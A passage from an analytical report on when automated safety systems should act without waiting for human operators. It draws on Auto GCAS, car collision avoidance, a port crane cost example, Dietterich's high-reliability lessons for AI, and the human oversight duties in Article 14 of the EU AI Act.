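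In May 2016, a student pilot training in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor, flying another aircraft, repeatedly told him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up from about 8,800 feet at roughly 650 knots, when it was less than ten seconds from the ground and the student was just regaining consciousness.

The system's developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. They are not neutral, and a few of those pilots might have recovered by themselves. But the system acts so late that pilots seldom still have time to recover, and in cases like the one in Arizona the pilot would almost certainly have died.

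Evidence from road vehicles covers far larger numbers. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared cars with and without collision-avoidance systems. Warnings alone reduced crashes into the back of another vehicle by 27%, while warnings combined with automatic braking reduced them by 50%. People who buy such systems may drive more carefully, but that would affect both figures, so it does not easily explain the gap.

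The port crane shows how a designer might weigh the costs. It misidentifies a van six times a year, and with four seconds' notice even a skilled supervisor fails 83% of the time, so about five vans are crushed each year. An automatic stop that worked 95% of the time would reduce this to 0.3. If a crushed van costs £30,000, the port would save about £140,000 a year. If each false stop costs £2,000, the automatic stop is worth having if it causes fewer than about 70 false stops a year.

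The case for letting software act without waiting for the operator is strongest when engineers can define the hazard precisely, the same response nearly always works, and a false activation does little harm. Auto GCAS meets these conditions well because the ground does not move, pulling up is nearly always right, and the manoeuvre lasts a few seconds. Its designers ranked their aims in the order "do no harm, do not impede, avoid collisions", and pilots can override it. The 737 MAX's software also acted without waiting for the pilots, but acting quickly helps only if the sensor reading is right, and in the aircraft's two fatal crashes it was wrong.

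### Keeping an operator who can refuse

An automatic recovery handles only the hazards that its designers defined. Auto GCAS does not protect a pilot against an engine fire or a collision with another aircraft. For other hazards, resilience engineers such as Woods would keep a person in the system who can see that the plan no longer fits and change it, as the crew of Qantas 32 did.

Researchers in human-centred design add that people often know things that the software cannot represent. Jalaeian and colleagues give the example of a marathon runner in hospital, whose healthy resting heart rate is low enough to keep setting off the alarm. A nurse who knows that the patient runs marathons can see that the alarm limit is wrong for this patient. The researchers' advice to designers includes making technology no more assertive than necessary and having it defer to people.

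This works only if operators have real authority, which means they can see what the software is acting on, have a control that stops it, and know that their employer will support them if they refuse. The driver who rejected Atocha's order used this kind of authority, and Renfe's new rule strengthens it by giving every driver written grounds for refusing. An operator who learns of a problem two seconds before the harm, and then takes the blame, has only nominal authority.

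Giving operators authority can also cause harm, because they sometimes override software that is right, as the safety officer in Punggol did. Suppose an automatic recovery is designed for 90% of failures and handles 95% of those. It then prevents harm in 85.5% of all failures. If an operator can rescue half of the rest, that adds about 7 percentage points. But if the operator can also interrupt the recovery, and wrongly does so in more than about one in 12 cases where it would have worked, the operator causes more harm than they prevent.

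The two arguments conflict less when designers separate decisions by how much time they allow. In the last few seconds, a well-tested automatic recovery should act, and overriding it should require a deliberate action. When there are minutes or hours, as on Qantas 32, people should decide what happens next. This division seems a little too neat, because the controllers at Toledo had minutes and still sent the train. Even people who have time need limits on what they can authorise, such as a maximum restart speed.

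### When not to deploy

Sometimes no combination of these options is good enough. In his AIhub article, Dietterich drew three lessons for AI from high-reliability organisations. The most important is that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. His example was facial recognition in police body cameras.

His other two lessons concern how to build the system. One is that people and AI should work together as a high-reliability organisation. He wants AI systems to look for anomalies and near misses in their own behaviour, in the human team and in their surroundings. They should combine several different models, so an error in one does less damage, and plan as events unfold instead of following a fixed policy. They should also keep track of what they and each operator are good at, so they can send a problem to the right person.

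The remaining lesson, and the least convincing of the three, is that AI should watch the organisation for signs of trouble, such as overconfidence, complacency or reduced attention, and be able to halt operations. Ford's BlueCruise could not reliably judge even one driver's attention, and judging whether a whole team is overconfident is much harder. Halting is also only useful if the system has a safe state and people have a safe way out of it.

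The lesson about deployment is much stronger, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. The main difficulty is deciding in advance which organisations qualify. Dietterich gives no threshold, but some signs are visible before an accident. An organisation that worries about small failures would treat 170 losses of a safety system in ten months as a warning, but Puente called the figure normal by European standards. An analyst can also check whether staff have time to examine each alarm, whether one shift tells the next about known faults, and whether a junior employee has ever stopped the work without being punished.

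Refusing to deploy a system can also lead to deaths. If human drivers kill ten people a year on some route, and an automated system with poor supervision would kill four, keeping the human drivers means six more deaths a year. The system should therefore be compared with what people would otherwise do, not with a perfect system. A refusal can also be partial. For example, the port could use its automatic crane only in a fenced yard that vans cannot enter.

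### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law now makes some of these questions compulsory. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the context and how autonomously the system acts. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people responsible to:

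- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

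These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Many of the systems in this report fall outside Article 14. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover Patriot or Auto GCAS. Aircraft, cars and trains mostly come under their own safety laws, and the Commission must bring new rules under those laws into line with the Act's requirements. The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, so much rigid software would not count.

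Where Article 14 does apply, it is hard to satisfy if the operator has only seconds to act. Its list resembles the conditions an operator needs to succeed, but it omits time. A working stop button can still be useless if the operator learns of the danger two seconds before the harm. Awareness of automation bias also offers little protection, since training does not reliably prevent it.

The Act asks for oversight measures that suit the context, so it probably allows people to oversee a fast high-risk system by setting its limits beforehand, watching how it performs and switching it off between events, without having to approve or be able to reverse each action. A power grid's operators could, for example, let software disconnect a failing line in a fraction of a second and then decide for themselves when to reconnect it. On a stricter reading, nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that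 acts faster than people can respond, which would make such high-risk systems unlawful and rule out some automatic recoveries that save lives.

This reading works only if the system is safe during the seconds when nobody can intervene. A provider who relies on it should have to show that the automatic response works, and should not be able to count the operator as a safeguard during those seconds. The Act sets no minimum probability that an operator will succeed and does not explicitly require a test like those in the previous section. A provider could therefore meet every item on the list with a trained supervisor, a clear screen and a stop button, even if the supervisor could not stop the system in time.
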